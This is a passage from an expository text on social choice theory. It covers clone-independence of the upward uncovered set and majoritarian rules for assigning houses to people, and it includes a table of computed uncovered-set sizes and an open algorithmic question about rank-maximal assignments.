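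Upward covering avoids this, because d ties with the party's candidates and so can't cover them. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* proves that the upward uncovered set is composition-consistent even with ties, and therefore independent of clones. The same reasoning applies to the two-sided version. Clones have identical results against every outsider, so an outsider that covers one of them covers them all.

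### Voting on assignments

Ties are common when people vote on how to divide things among themselves. Suppose n people must each receive one of n houses, and each cares only about their own. If two assignments differ only in that two people swap houses, nobody else has a preference between them, so the vote is either two to nothing or a tie, even if n is odd.

There are n! ways to assign n objects to n people, and *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* studies which of these assignments the top cycle and the uncovered set select. With five or more people, the top cycle contains either one or two assignments, or all but at most two of them.

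The uncovered set can also be very large. If everyone ranks the houses in the same order, relabeling the people can turn any assignment into any other without changing the majority results. Every assignment is therefore uncovered, and with ten people and ten houses there are 3,628,800 of them.

But such cases seem to be rare. The researchers computed the uncovered sets for every possible collection of preferences among five people, apart from those that differ only in names, and for 1,000 random ones among seven:

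| | Five people | Seven people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible assignments | 120 | 5,040 |
| Collections of preferences | 9,078,630 | 1,000 |
| Most common size, two-sided UC | 2 | 2 |
| Most common size, downward UC | 2 | 2 |
| Most common size, upward UC | 2 | 4 |

The two-sided and downward versions were almost identical. The upward version was the smallest on average because there is often an assignment that no other assignment beats, and such an assignment upward covers everything it beats. The results for seven people assume that each person's ranking is random, so they may not hold when people largely agree about which houses are best.

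Because UC can be so large, no algorithm can always list it in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether there is a fast way to find one uncovered assignment, or to check whether a given assignment is uncovered. *Rank-maximal* assignments give as many people as possible their first choice, then as many as possible their second, and so on. With up to five people, every rank-maximal assignment is uncovered. If this is true for any number of people, existing algorithms for finding rank-maximal assignments would also find an uncovered assignment in polynomial time.
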